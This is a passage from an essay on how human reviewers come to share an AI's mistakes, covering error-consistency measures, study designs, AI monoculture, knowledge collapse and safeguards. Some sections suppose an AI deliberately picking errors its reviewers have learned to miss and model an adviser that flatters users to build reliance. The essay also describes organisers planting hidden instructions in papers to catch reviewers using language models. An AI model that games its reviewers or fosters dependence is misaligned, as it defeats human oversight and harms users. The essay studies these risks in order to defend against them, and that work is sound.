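Researchers can allow for this by comparing the agreement they observe with what they would expect from two independent judges of the same accuracy:

chance-corrected agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

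The result is 0 for independent judges and 1 for judges who always agree. If the reviewer with 92% accuracy agrees with the AI on 93% of cases, the result is (0.93 − 0.878) / (1 − 0.878), or about 0.43.

The difference between 87.8% and 93% looks small, but it greatly changes what she catches. Here are two reviewers who are each right on 920 cases out of 1,000:

| | Independent reviewer | Reviewer who agrees on 93% |
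|---|---|---|
| Both right | 874 | 900 |
| Only the AI wrong | 46 | 20 |
| Only the reviewer wrong | 76 | 50 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 30 |

The AI makes 50 mistakes in both columns. The independent reviewer misses four of them and the other misses 30.

The formula is known as Cohen's kappa. To test whether image-recognition networks use the same strategies as people, *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) applied it to whether each answer was right or wrong and called the result *error consistency*. When networks and people named the objects in 160 line drawings, their errors fell on the same drawings hardly more often than chance would predict. But people's errors overlapped with other people's well above chance, so a study of convergence has to measure the starting level of overlap rather than assume it is zero.

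*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets the score as a rate of copying. If two judges are equally accurate, the score is the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other, judging the rest independently, to produce the same overlap. When their accuracies differ, the formula needs a correction. For the reviewer who scored 0.43, the corrected formula gives a copying rate of about 55%. This is only an interpretation, since she could get the same score without copying anything.

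Unequal accuracy also limits how high the score can go. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time and repeats every one of the AI's mistakes scores only 0.35. If her accuracy rises to 92%, her score more than doubles to 0.75, even though she still repeats every one of those mistakes. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) concludes that such gaps in accuracy partly explain why people and networks had scored so low.

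Error consistency has another limitation when a question has more than two possible answers. If the AI diagnoses one wrong disease and the doctor another, error consistency counts this as agreement. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that counts two wrong answers as agreement only when they are the same. The measure can also account for how confident each judge was.

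### Why the AI's mistakes are the informative cases

On a yes-or-no case that the AI gets right, agreeing with it and being right are the same thing. A reviewer who is improving should agree with the AI less often only on cases it gets wrong.

Ordinary work supplies few such cases. Klein and colleagues found that even with 400 cases, the confidence interval for error consistency could be about 0.2 wide. They recommend at least 1,000 cases and an accuracy of around 75%, and no more than 90%. An AI that is right 95% of the time exceeds that limit.

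Researchers can get around this by choosing test cases so that the AI is wrong on half of them. Klein and colleagues' correction then disappears, and error consistency becomes a simple subtraction:

(reviewer's error rate where the AI is wrong) − (reviewer's error rate where the AI is right)

The reviewer in the right-hand column of the table was wrong on 60% of the cases the AI got wrong (30 of 50) and 5% of the other cases (50 of 950). The difference is 55 points, the same as her copying rate. It would be zero for a reviewer whose errors were unrelated to the AI's. In practice the difference will usually start above zero, so the evidence of convergence is that it grows over time.

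### Other reasons the overlap can grow

Even a growing overlap in mistakes doesn't show that the AI caused it, because the reviewer and the AI may have learned from the same material. If a new textbook wrongly describes a type of shadow as harmless, radiologists who read it and a program trained on labels from such radiologists will start missing the same cancers. A comparison group that reads the textbook but doesn't use the program would start missing them too.

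People can also influence the AI. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 people ranked items by their usefulness for survival, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and then submitted a final version. Their first rankings contained an average of 2.2 wrong items, meaning items that experts would have left out. Each additional wrong item was associated with about 0.25 more wrong items in GPT-4o's advice. Some of this association may arise because people and the model tend to make the same mistakes. But after some participants had learned to keep their own assumptions out of their prompts, GPT-4o became less likely than in the comparison group to put a wrong item in exactly the position the user had given it.

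A researcher who took the AI's answers from such conversations would therefore overestimate how far people had moved toward it. She should put each test case to the AI in a fresh session that contains nothing from the reviewer.

Agreement can also rise because people leave. Suppose 80 of a hospital network's 100 readers miss half of the cancers the program misses, and the other 20, who distrust it, miss only a tenth. On average, the readers miss 42% of those cancers. If the 20 resign, the average rises to 50%, even though nobody's judgment has changed. Researchers can avoid mistaking this for drift by comparing each person only with their own earlier results, and by trying to test those who leave.

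People who like AI may drop out too. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had experienced programmers submit tasks, then randomly allowed or banned AI on each one. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one completed none of the tasks for which it was banned. Others declined to take part, though a pay cut from $150 an hour to $50 may also have put them off. In a study of convergence, the heaviest users might skip the unaided tests, and the remaining participants would look more independent of AI than the profession is.

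Finally, the AI may change. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run experiments on how AI affects people's performance. One described a model that began refusing more requests after an update, when the earlier version was no longer available. If an update removes half of a program's mistakes, a reviewer who picked up those mistakes from it and still makes them will look more independent of it than she is. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends using the same version throughout a study. Over several years this is often impractical, and a hospital shouldn't keep a worse program for the sake of research. But researchers can run every version on the test cases and save its answers. If reviewers keep making mistakes that only the version they trained with made, that is better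 evidence of convergence than agreement with the current version.

### Four study designs

Archives from before an AI arrived are the easiest evidence to get, because they don't require an experiment. They show how experts judged before they could have learned anything from the AI. Records from after its arrival are usually less useful because the experts saw the AI's answer before recording their own, as in the weather service's archive. Archives work best where the rules or the setting prevent experts from consulting the AI, as in tournament chess and Go.

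Staggered adoption adds a comparison group. A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that companies often introduce products in phases anyway, so coordinating with academics would take little extra effort. If the installers' schedule, for example, determines which hospitals get a program first, the hospitals still waiting show how readers' judgments would have changed without it. The comparison is much weaker if enthusiastic hospitals go first, because their staff may differ in other ways. The comparison also ends once every hospital has the program.

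An organisation can instead withhold the AI's output from experts on a random sample of everyday cases while still recording it. This produces unaided judgments and the matching AI answers year after year, from experts doing their real jobs. The Polish colonoscopy study came close, but it lacked the program's answers for the unaided examinations. On its own, this design can't show whether experts' judgment would have changed anyway. They may also look harder when they notice the AI is missing. In medicine, patients in the sample may be worse off without the AI.

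The strongest design is to randomly assign experts to AIs with different defaults and later test them without any AI. If each group drifts toward its own AI, shared textbooks, growing skill or the truth can't explain the difference. For choices between reasonable options, researchers can set the defaults by coin flip, as Anthropic did in its study of data analysts, though that study had no unaided test afterwards. For errors, they would have to find existing systems that make different mistakes. This may be getting harder, since Goel and colleagues found that language models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

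### Comparison groups that use AI anyway

All of these designs need some people, or at least some judgments, that are free of AI. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees compared this with drug trials, where patients who don't receive the new drug probably can't get it elsewhere. But someone in a study's "no AI" group can open a chatbot on her phone.

The evidence on how often this happens varies widely. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) estimated that 13% of the people who were supposed to work alone had used AI. The researchers had direct evidence for 6%, such as pieces of a chatbot conversation in the answer, and inferred the other 7% from sudden jumps in word count. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports behaviour that could indicate AI use in 45% of participants in one study, which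 is an upper limit because the behaviour can also have innocent causes.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, two websites where researchers recruit participants. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk of using AI, mostly from patterns of copying and pasting. They suspected no one in a separate group of 50 on Prolific whom they had asked not to use AI. That is encouraging, but the difference could be chance, because the 8% in the original group was only four people. Nobody on Prolific admitted to using AI.

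Experts also break rules against using AI. The International Conference on Machine Learning banned some of its 2026 peer reviewers from using language models, and all of them had agreed to the ban. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers added an instruction to each paper, invisible to human readers, telling any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. The phrases were chosen at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer would almost never use both by accident. The organisers caught 506 reviewers, who had written 795 reviews with AI. The true number is probably higher, since this method detects only reviewers who give the paper to a model and leave both phrases in the text.

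Secret AI use can bias a study of convergence in either direction. If members of the comparison group use AI in their daily work, they may converge too, which shrinks the difference between the groups. If people who normally work with the AI also consult it during the "unaided" test, their answers will match the AI's because they deferred to it, and researchers will mistake this for carryover from their earlier work. Researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested monitoring, restricted laptops, and a period after the study when participants can admit to using AI without penalty. For the test itself, a supervised room and a computer with no internet connection would be safer than relying on participants to admit AI use.

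The meaning of "without AI" also shifts over time. One interviewee noted that programmers had autocomplete before they had AI assistants, so any comparison is with the tools people use at the time. Another described a "boiling frog" problem, in which the reference point moves too gradually for anyone to notice a large total change. If a hospital compares each year's readings only with the previous year's, a drift of one point a year will look like noise. It should keep the first year's results and compare every later year with them.

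### A sketch of a three-year study

A study of mammogram readers could combine several of these designs. The following is only a sketch, and the numbers are illustrative.

A national screening service is about to introduce two approved detection programs, A and B. It randomly assigns 60 hospitals, each with about five readers, to get A now, B now, or one of the two after two years. It assigns whole hospitals because colleagues discuss cases and could pass on what they learned from a program.

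The researchers choose test cases by running both programs on old films for which later records show who had cancer. Each test includes 40 cancers that only A misses, 40 that only B misses, 40 that both miss and 40 that both find. It also includes 80 films of healthy women, so that a reader can't do well by calling every film suspicious. If each program misses 10% of cancers and the other finds half of those, four such tests need an archive of about 3,200 cancers.

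Everyone in the study reads a set of films unaided, under supervision, before the AI programs arrive, and a new set after one, two and three years. None of them learns the answers until the study ends. Whenever a program changes, the researchers run the films through it again and record which of its mistakes remain.

*Outcome.* For readers who use A or B, the main measure is

(share missed of cancers only her program misses) − (share missed of cancers only the other program misses)

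and how much this has changed since the first test. Suppose readers start by missing 30% of each kind. Three years later they miss 38% of the cancers that only their own program misses, and 31% of those that only the other one misses. The gap has grown by 7 points. Deskilling or tiredness should raise both shares about equally and leave the gap alone. If a new textbook makes everyone miss more of A's kind, the gap will widen for A's users and narrow for B's, and the two changes will cancel out in the average.

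Before starting, the researchers would state the smallest change they consider important, say 5 points. If 160 of the 200 readers who start with a program complete the study, chance variation in individual readings would give a margin of error of a little over 2 points, and real differences between readers and hospitals would widen it somewhat. If the whole 95% confidence interval after three years lay below 5 points, the study would be good evidence against convergence large enough to matter, provided that the hospitals' records showed that readers had used the programs regularly and often followed them. Readers who ignored a program would have had little chance to learn from it. To claim convergence, the researchers could adopt the stricter threshold that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets for new causal claims, a p-value below 0.005.

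Comparing A's users with B's can't reveal a drift toward mistakes that both programs make, so the researchers would also compare both groups with readers at the waiting hospitals on the 40 cancers that both programs miss. If users came to miss more of these than the waiting readers did, but no more of the cancers that both programs find, they would probably have picked up the programs' shared blind spot. The waiting hospitals get a program too after two years, so this comparison could miss a slower drift.

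## Whether convergence toward a more accurate AI is a safety problem

If such a study found that radiologists start to make the same mistakes as their program, the screening service might still decide to take no action. Radiologists can learn a lot from a program that misses fewer cancers than they do, and people pick up a few errors from any teacher. Studying with engines has made Go professionals better players, even if they also learned some of the engines' faults. A reviewer may also be independent only because she lacks knowledge built into the AI, and then her objections mostly waste the time of whoever has to look into them.

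An organisation asks an expert to review an AI's work so that she'll catch its mistakes, and she can get worse at this even as her other judgements improve.

### Fewer false alarms, more shared errors

Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is wrong on 5% of cases. A reviewer is wrong on 20%, whether or not the AI is right. They are both wrong on 0.05 × 0.20 = 1% of all cases, and she objects to a correct answer on 0.95 × 0.20 = 19%. After some years of working with the AI, she is wrong on only 8% of cases but misses 60% of the AI's mistakes. They are now both wrong on 0.05 × 0.60 = 3% of all cases, and she objects to a correct answer on 8% − 3% = 5%.

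| In 1,000 cases | Before convergence | After convergence |
|---|---|---|
| AI mistakes she catches | 40 | 20 |
| Shared errors | 10 | 30 |
| Mistaken objections | 190 | 50 |

By most measures she has become a much better reviewer. Even her objections are more likely to be right, with 20 of 70 correct now compared with 40 of 230 before. But she now misses three times as many of the AI's mistakes.

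Whether that is a good trade depends on what happens when she objects. If her answer simply replaces the AI's, the final error rate is her own, which has fallen from 20% to 8%. The organisation would then do better still with no reviewer, since the AI alone is wrong on 5% of cases. If each objection instead starts an investigation that finds the right answer, the only errors left are those she shares with the AI, which have risen from 1% to 3% of cases. Per 1,000 cases, the organisation runs 160 fewer investigations but lets through 20 more mistakes, so it is worse off overall if a missed mistake is worse than having to run eight investigations. That is true of a missed cancer but probably not of a misfiled invoice.

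A more accurate AI can make up for a reviewer who catches fewer of its mistakes. If the AI's error rate drops to 1% and the reviewer still misses 60% of its errors, she will miss errors in 0.6% of cases, fewer than before her judgment converged with the AI's. An independent reviewer would miss them in only 0.2% of cases, so convergence still lets more errors through. She may also come to miss more than 60%, because if the developers fix the obvious mistakes first, most of those that remain may be ones she has learned to overlook.

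The balance therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong, how many of its mistakes the reviewer misses, and how the harm from a missed mistake compares with the burden of an investigation.

### Unfamiliar cases and shared models

Developers measure an AI's error rate on the cases they have available. Suppose a hospital buys a new type of scanner, and the AI is wrong on 30% of its images until someone notices. If each reviewer still missed the same proportion of the AI's mistakes, the independent reviewer would share the AI's errors on 6% of cases and the converged reviewer on 18%. KataGo's blind spot involved positions that almost never came up in its games, so a low average error rate did not reveal it.

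Adding reviewers helps much less if they all learned from the same AI. Three reviewers who each miss 20% of its mistakes, independently of one another, will together miss only 0.8% of them. But if all three have learned to overlook the same 60%, the three together will miss as many as one would alone.

Researchers call reliance on a single model *monoculture*, by analogy with a crop that one disease can wipe out. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can make decisions worse even when nothing unusual happens. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm either has its own staff rank the candidates or uses an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate left on its list.

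Here is a made-up example. One of three candidates is excellent and the other two are equally mediocre. A firm's staff rank the excellent one first 50% of the time, second 20% and last 30%. The algorithm does better, at 58%, 20% and 22%. If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires her whenever she is in its top two, which is 78% of the time. If both use their own staff, the firm that chooses first hires her 50% of the time. When it doesn't, the other firm's separate ranking puts her above the remaining candidate 60% of the time, so one of them hires her in

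50% + 50% × 0.6 = 80%

of cases. Yet whatever its rival does, each firm improves its own chances by using the algorithm. Both therefore adopt it, and each ends up with a 39% chance of hiring her instead of 40%.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions, some algorithm will produce this result no matter how accurate the firms' staff are. One condition is that when two separate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each list's first choice is better on average than its second. The other is that the firm choosing second does better when its rival ranks less accurately.

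The loss in the example is only two percentage points, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which calculates how much a hiring market with shared advice can lose, concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that setting. Neither result applies directly to reviewers, because they don't compete for cases as firms compete for candidates. But Kleinberg and Raghavan's reason for valuing a separate ranking does apply, because a second opinion adds little if it comes from the same source as the first.

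### Human judgments as training data

Developers often train new versions of an AI on people's judgments, including corrections by its users. The converged reviewer's answers are more accurate than the independent reviewer's, with 80 errors in 1,000 cases rather than 200. But if several independent people judge each case and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote will remove most of those errors. It can't remove the 30 shared errors if everyone learned them from the AI, and the next version will then be trained to repeat them.

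Developers may not notice this happening. *RAG Collapse* (2026), a study of models that look up documents before they answer, gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films and then writes the article herself. The model chose the films, but software that detects AI-written text won't flag the article. Writers who copy from Google's top results cause a similar problem, though AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

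How fast the AI updates may matter too. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an AI that learns from people's beliefs while they learn from it. Some ways of weighting its training data reliably help people learn if the AI updates slowly enough, but almost none help across a wide range of conditions if it updates too fast. In the model, replacing several specialised systems with a single global one also makes learning worse on at least one subject.

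These calculations assume that the AI's mistakes are accidental. An AI trying to get something past its reviewers would choose cases they were likely to miss. The converged reviewer catches 40% of the AI's accidental mistakes, but she would catch none of the deliberate ones if it kept to the kinds she has learned to overlook. An independent reviewer has blind spots too, but the AI would find them harder to predict because it didn't cause them.

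### An adviser rewarded for approval

An AI could also benefit from making people rely on it, even if its only goal is their approval. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, modelled an AI that can do nothing except give advice. The user follows it a fraction ε of the time and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. In each round, the adviser can give its most helpful answer or a slightly less useful one that builds reliance, for example by flattering her. If reliance doesn't fade between rounds, the second kind of answer changes it to

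new ε = ε + η(1 − ε)

where η is how strongly the message builds reliance. The adviser's reward is the user's approval. Oberman assumes that approval rises with reliance, because someone who has stopped second-guessing the advice will rate the same answer higher.

In his numerical example, a reliance-building message costs the adviser 0.1 points of approval immediately. It raises ε from 0 to 0.01, which adds 0.01 points in every later round, and the adviser values each round's approval at 95% of the previous round's. In a session of 15 rounds, a message in the first round has 14 later rounds in which to pay off, and the extra approval is worth

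0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) ≈ 0.097

which is less than it cost. With a 16th round, it is worth about 0.102, so the adviser gains by building reliance. If the session never ended, the adviser would continue until the user followed it almost half the time, and a more patient adviser would go further.

A safety check of single messages wouldn't catch this, because each message has only a small effect. Oberman proves that a fixed cap on ε limits how much control the user can lose, and that resetting ε often enough removes the adviser's incentive to raise it. He treats wiping the adviser's memory as such a reset. Neither measure undoes the results of advice the user has already followed. A reset also does little if the user still trusts the adviser afterwards, and a reviewer's habits are in her own memory, which the developer can't wipe.

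Oberman's proof concerns an ideal adviser, and he has no data on real ones. Whether a real AI has this incentive depends partly on its training. If developers reward each answer separately, approval gained in later conversations never counts toward the reward. Oberman's model also describes deference rather than convergence, because it leaves out people who use the advice to form their own plans. It leaves out deskilling too, which Oberman says would add a loss that neither safeguard limits.

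### Models of knowledge collapse

Heavy use of AI may also reduce what a whole profession knows. Peterson (2024) argues in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* that language models tend to give answers near the centre of the range of human views, so people who rely on them may lose sight of the rest. In an example reported by The Decoder, a model asked what causes inflation answers "monetary policy", which isn't false but is only one of several explanations.

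Peterson's model, as reproduced in *How AI Might Be Recycling—and Shrinking—Knowledge*, represents the truth as a bell-shaped curve with rare ideas in its tails. People decide whether looking for new knowledge is worthwhile for them, and those who look add what they find to a public pool. Public knowledge is an estimate based on the 100 most recent contributions, and it collapses when that estimate is far from the true curve. One weakness of the model is that the public forgets everything older, whereas real professions have libraries. But a rare idea kept only in a library won't help a reviewer who never thinks to look for it.

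In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model how people's effort to learn changes when AI gives them accurate advice. A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about her patient and also adds a little to what medicine knows. She makes all of the effort, but most of the benefit of the general knowledge goes to others. If an AI gives her accurate advice about each patient, she makes less effort and adds less to general knowledge. This knowledge goes out of date unless people renew it, and in the model, advice about a particular patient is useless to a doctor who lacks general knowledge.

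The outcome depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the return to effort falls. The model contains a self-reinforcing trap, in which general knowledge dwindles to nothing, only if the elasticity of effort is above 4. At an elasticity of 4, a 10% fall in the return would reduce effort by about a third. Above 4, a profession needs a minimum stock of knowledge to avoid the trap, and a more accurate AI raises that minimum until no stock is large enough. Below 4, there is no trap, but a more accurate AI still reduces the profession's knowledge. In both cases, more accurate AI makes people better off up to a point and worse off beyond it, while better sharing of human knowledge always helps.

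The MIT Stone Center, which published the working paper, says the model would imply a policy in which governments ban AI agents until general knowledge recovers, then permanently cap the agents' accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, consider such a cap politically unrealistic because no company wants to make its own product worse. They prefer better sharing of knowledge.

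They also object that nobody has measured the elasticity on which the result depends. Doctors and engineers can be sued or lose their licences and reputations, so they may keep making an effort even when an AI answers well. The number of new questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release. This drop is consistent with the model, but programmers may have moved the same reasoning to private chats.

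Kallel and El Louadi point out that AI can also produce general knowledge, such as AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures. Acemoglu and colleagues examined a version in which AI generates some knowledge itself. Their main conclusions held as long as AI couldn't fully replace human effort, although some general knowledge survived the collapse. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, criticises a different assumption, that generations consist of identical people and never overlap. She argues that including older people who live alongside the young would change Acemoglu and colleagues' results about stability.

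Even if the model is right, the effect it describes is closer to deskilling than to convergence. But that effect would weaken many reviewers at once, and a hospital couldn't solve the problem by hiring from elsewhere.

People may avoid the worst outcome if they notice when copying fails. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes Collins and colleagues' simulation of *Rogers' paradox*. Copying others takes less effort than learning for oneself, yet it may leave a population no better off on average, because copiers depend on other people continuing to learn. Adding an AI that tracked the population's average didn't remove the paradox. It disappeared when people whose copied answer failed went on to learn for themselves, which people can do only if they find out that the answer failed.

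### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, extend the concern from professions to whole societies. They argue that the economy, culture and the state serve people partly because they depend on people to run them. As AI replaces human work and thinking, they depend on people less, and people lose influence over them. A government that raises most of its taxes from AI companies, for example, has less reason to fear a general strike.

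When people lose influence in one area, they can lose it in others, because economic power shapes culture and politics, and cultural change affects the economy and politics. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose influence in this way, which they regard as an existential catastrophe. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a longer version of the argument, stresses that this could happen without a sudden leap in AI's abilities or a hostile AI.

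The argument doesn't depend on convergence, but convergence could make the process harder to notice. People might keep their votes and the right to veto an AI's decisions, but use them against it less and less because they had come to judge as it does. An observer would see people approving the AI's proposals and might reasonably conclude that it was doing what they wanted.

One reply is that other institutions can correct each problem as it arises, as when states regulate companies or culture influences states. *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* answers that each remedy assumes the other institution still depends on people, when AI is reducing that dependence everywhere at once. Whether that is true is an empirical question about how quickly each institution changes.

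*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind and notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks how well institutions serve people today. If institutions already respond poorly to people, Kulveit and colleagues may have misjudged how much influence people have to lose, and their proposed remedies may rely on corrections that don't work.

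### Asking people before they see the AI's answer

One safeguard is to collect people's judgments before they see any AI advice. Berger and colleagues simulated one such procedure, the *hybrid confirmation tree*, which uses a human tiebreaker. It was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who decided after seeing the AI's advice.

However, when the AI was wrong, the tree was right about 12 percentage points less often than people who had seen the AI's advice. Those who had started with the correct answer kept it 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the tiebreakers. The tree still did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

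The tree corrects a mistake by the AI only if both reviewers are right. In the worked example, two independent reviewers would both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the AI's mistakes, so the tree would correct 32 of the 50. Two converged reviewers would both be right on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, or eight of the 50, if their errors were otherwise unrelated. But the tree's overall accuracy would rise from 94.4% to about 95.5%, because converged reviewers rarely overrule the AI when it is right. A hospital that tracked only overall accuracy would therefore think its safeguard was improving, even though it was correcting fewer of the AI's mistakes.

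An organisation that cares most about the AI's mistakes could instead investigate every disagreement thoroughly. The independent reviewer would then expose 40 of the 50 mistakes, and the converged reviewer would expose 20. Even the ordinary tree takes a lot of staff time, since it needed a second person in 22–49% of cases. Berger and colleagues suggest saving senior experts for the tiebreaks. This uses their time well, but those experts may also have worked with the AI longest.

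If a hospital asks a reviewer for her judgment before showing her the AI's, and records both, it can check whether she increasingly misses the same cases as the AI once the right answers are known. Asking her first doesn't remove what she has already learned from the AI.

### Keeping some checks separate from the AI

An organisation could keep some reviewers away from the AI. Suppose they re-examine the 930 of every 1,000 cases that the converged reviewer approved, 30 of which have wrong answers. If they too are wrong on 20% of cases, independently of both the AI and the first reviewer, they will find 24 of the 30 mistakes. They will also object to 180 correct answers, so the organisation must investigate 204 objections to find 24 mistakes. It could instead have them check a random tenth of the approved cases, which would catch few mistakes but give an estimate of how many get through.

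These reviewers would need to work regularly without AI to stay skilled, as some doctors recommend for their own profession. They would also lack what daily users learn about a system, such as which of its answers to distrust. And they can pick up its habits from colleagues, textbooks and AI-edited reports without using it themselves, so an organisation should test their independence.

Giving reviewers different models costs less. Suppose a reviewer who learned from model B misses 60% of the mistakes B makes and 20% of others. If B also makes half of model A's mistakes, she will miss

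0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 40%

of A's mistakes, compared with 60% for someone who learned from A. The benefit shrinks as models come to make the same mistakes, which Goel and colleagues found happening as they become more capable. Some reviewers would also have to learn from a less accurate model, and would probably make more mistakes of their own as a result.

Some claims can be checked without relying on a person's judgment or another AI, which avoids both problems. A forecast doesn't affect the thermometer reading used to check it, and a mathematical proof that a program never reads outside its memory is valid whoever wrote the program. But proofs take a lot of work and cover only the properties someone thought to specify. Ordinary software tests take less work, but if the AI that wrote the code also wrote the tests, both may leave out the same case. Medical outcomes may take years to appear,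 and choices like the data analysts' have no right answer to check against.
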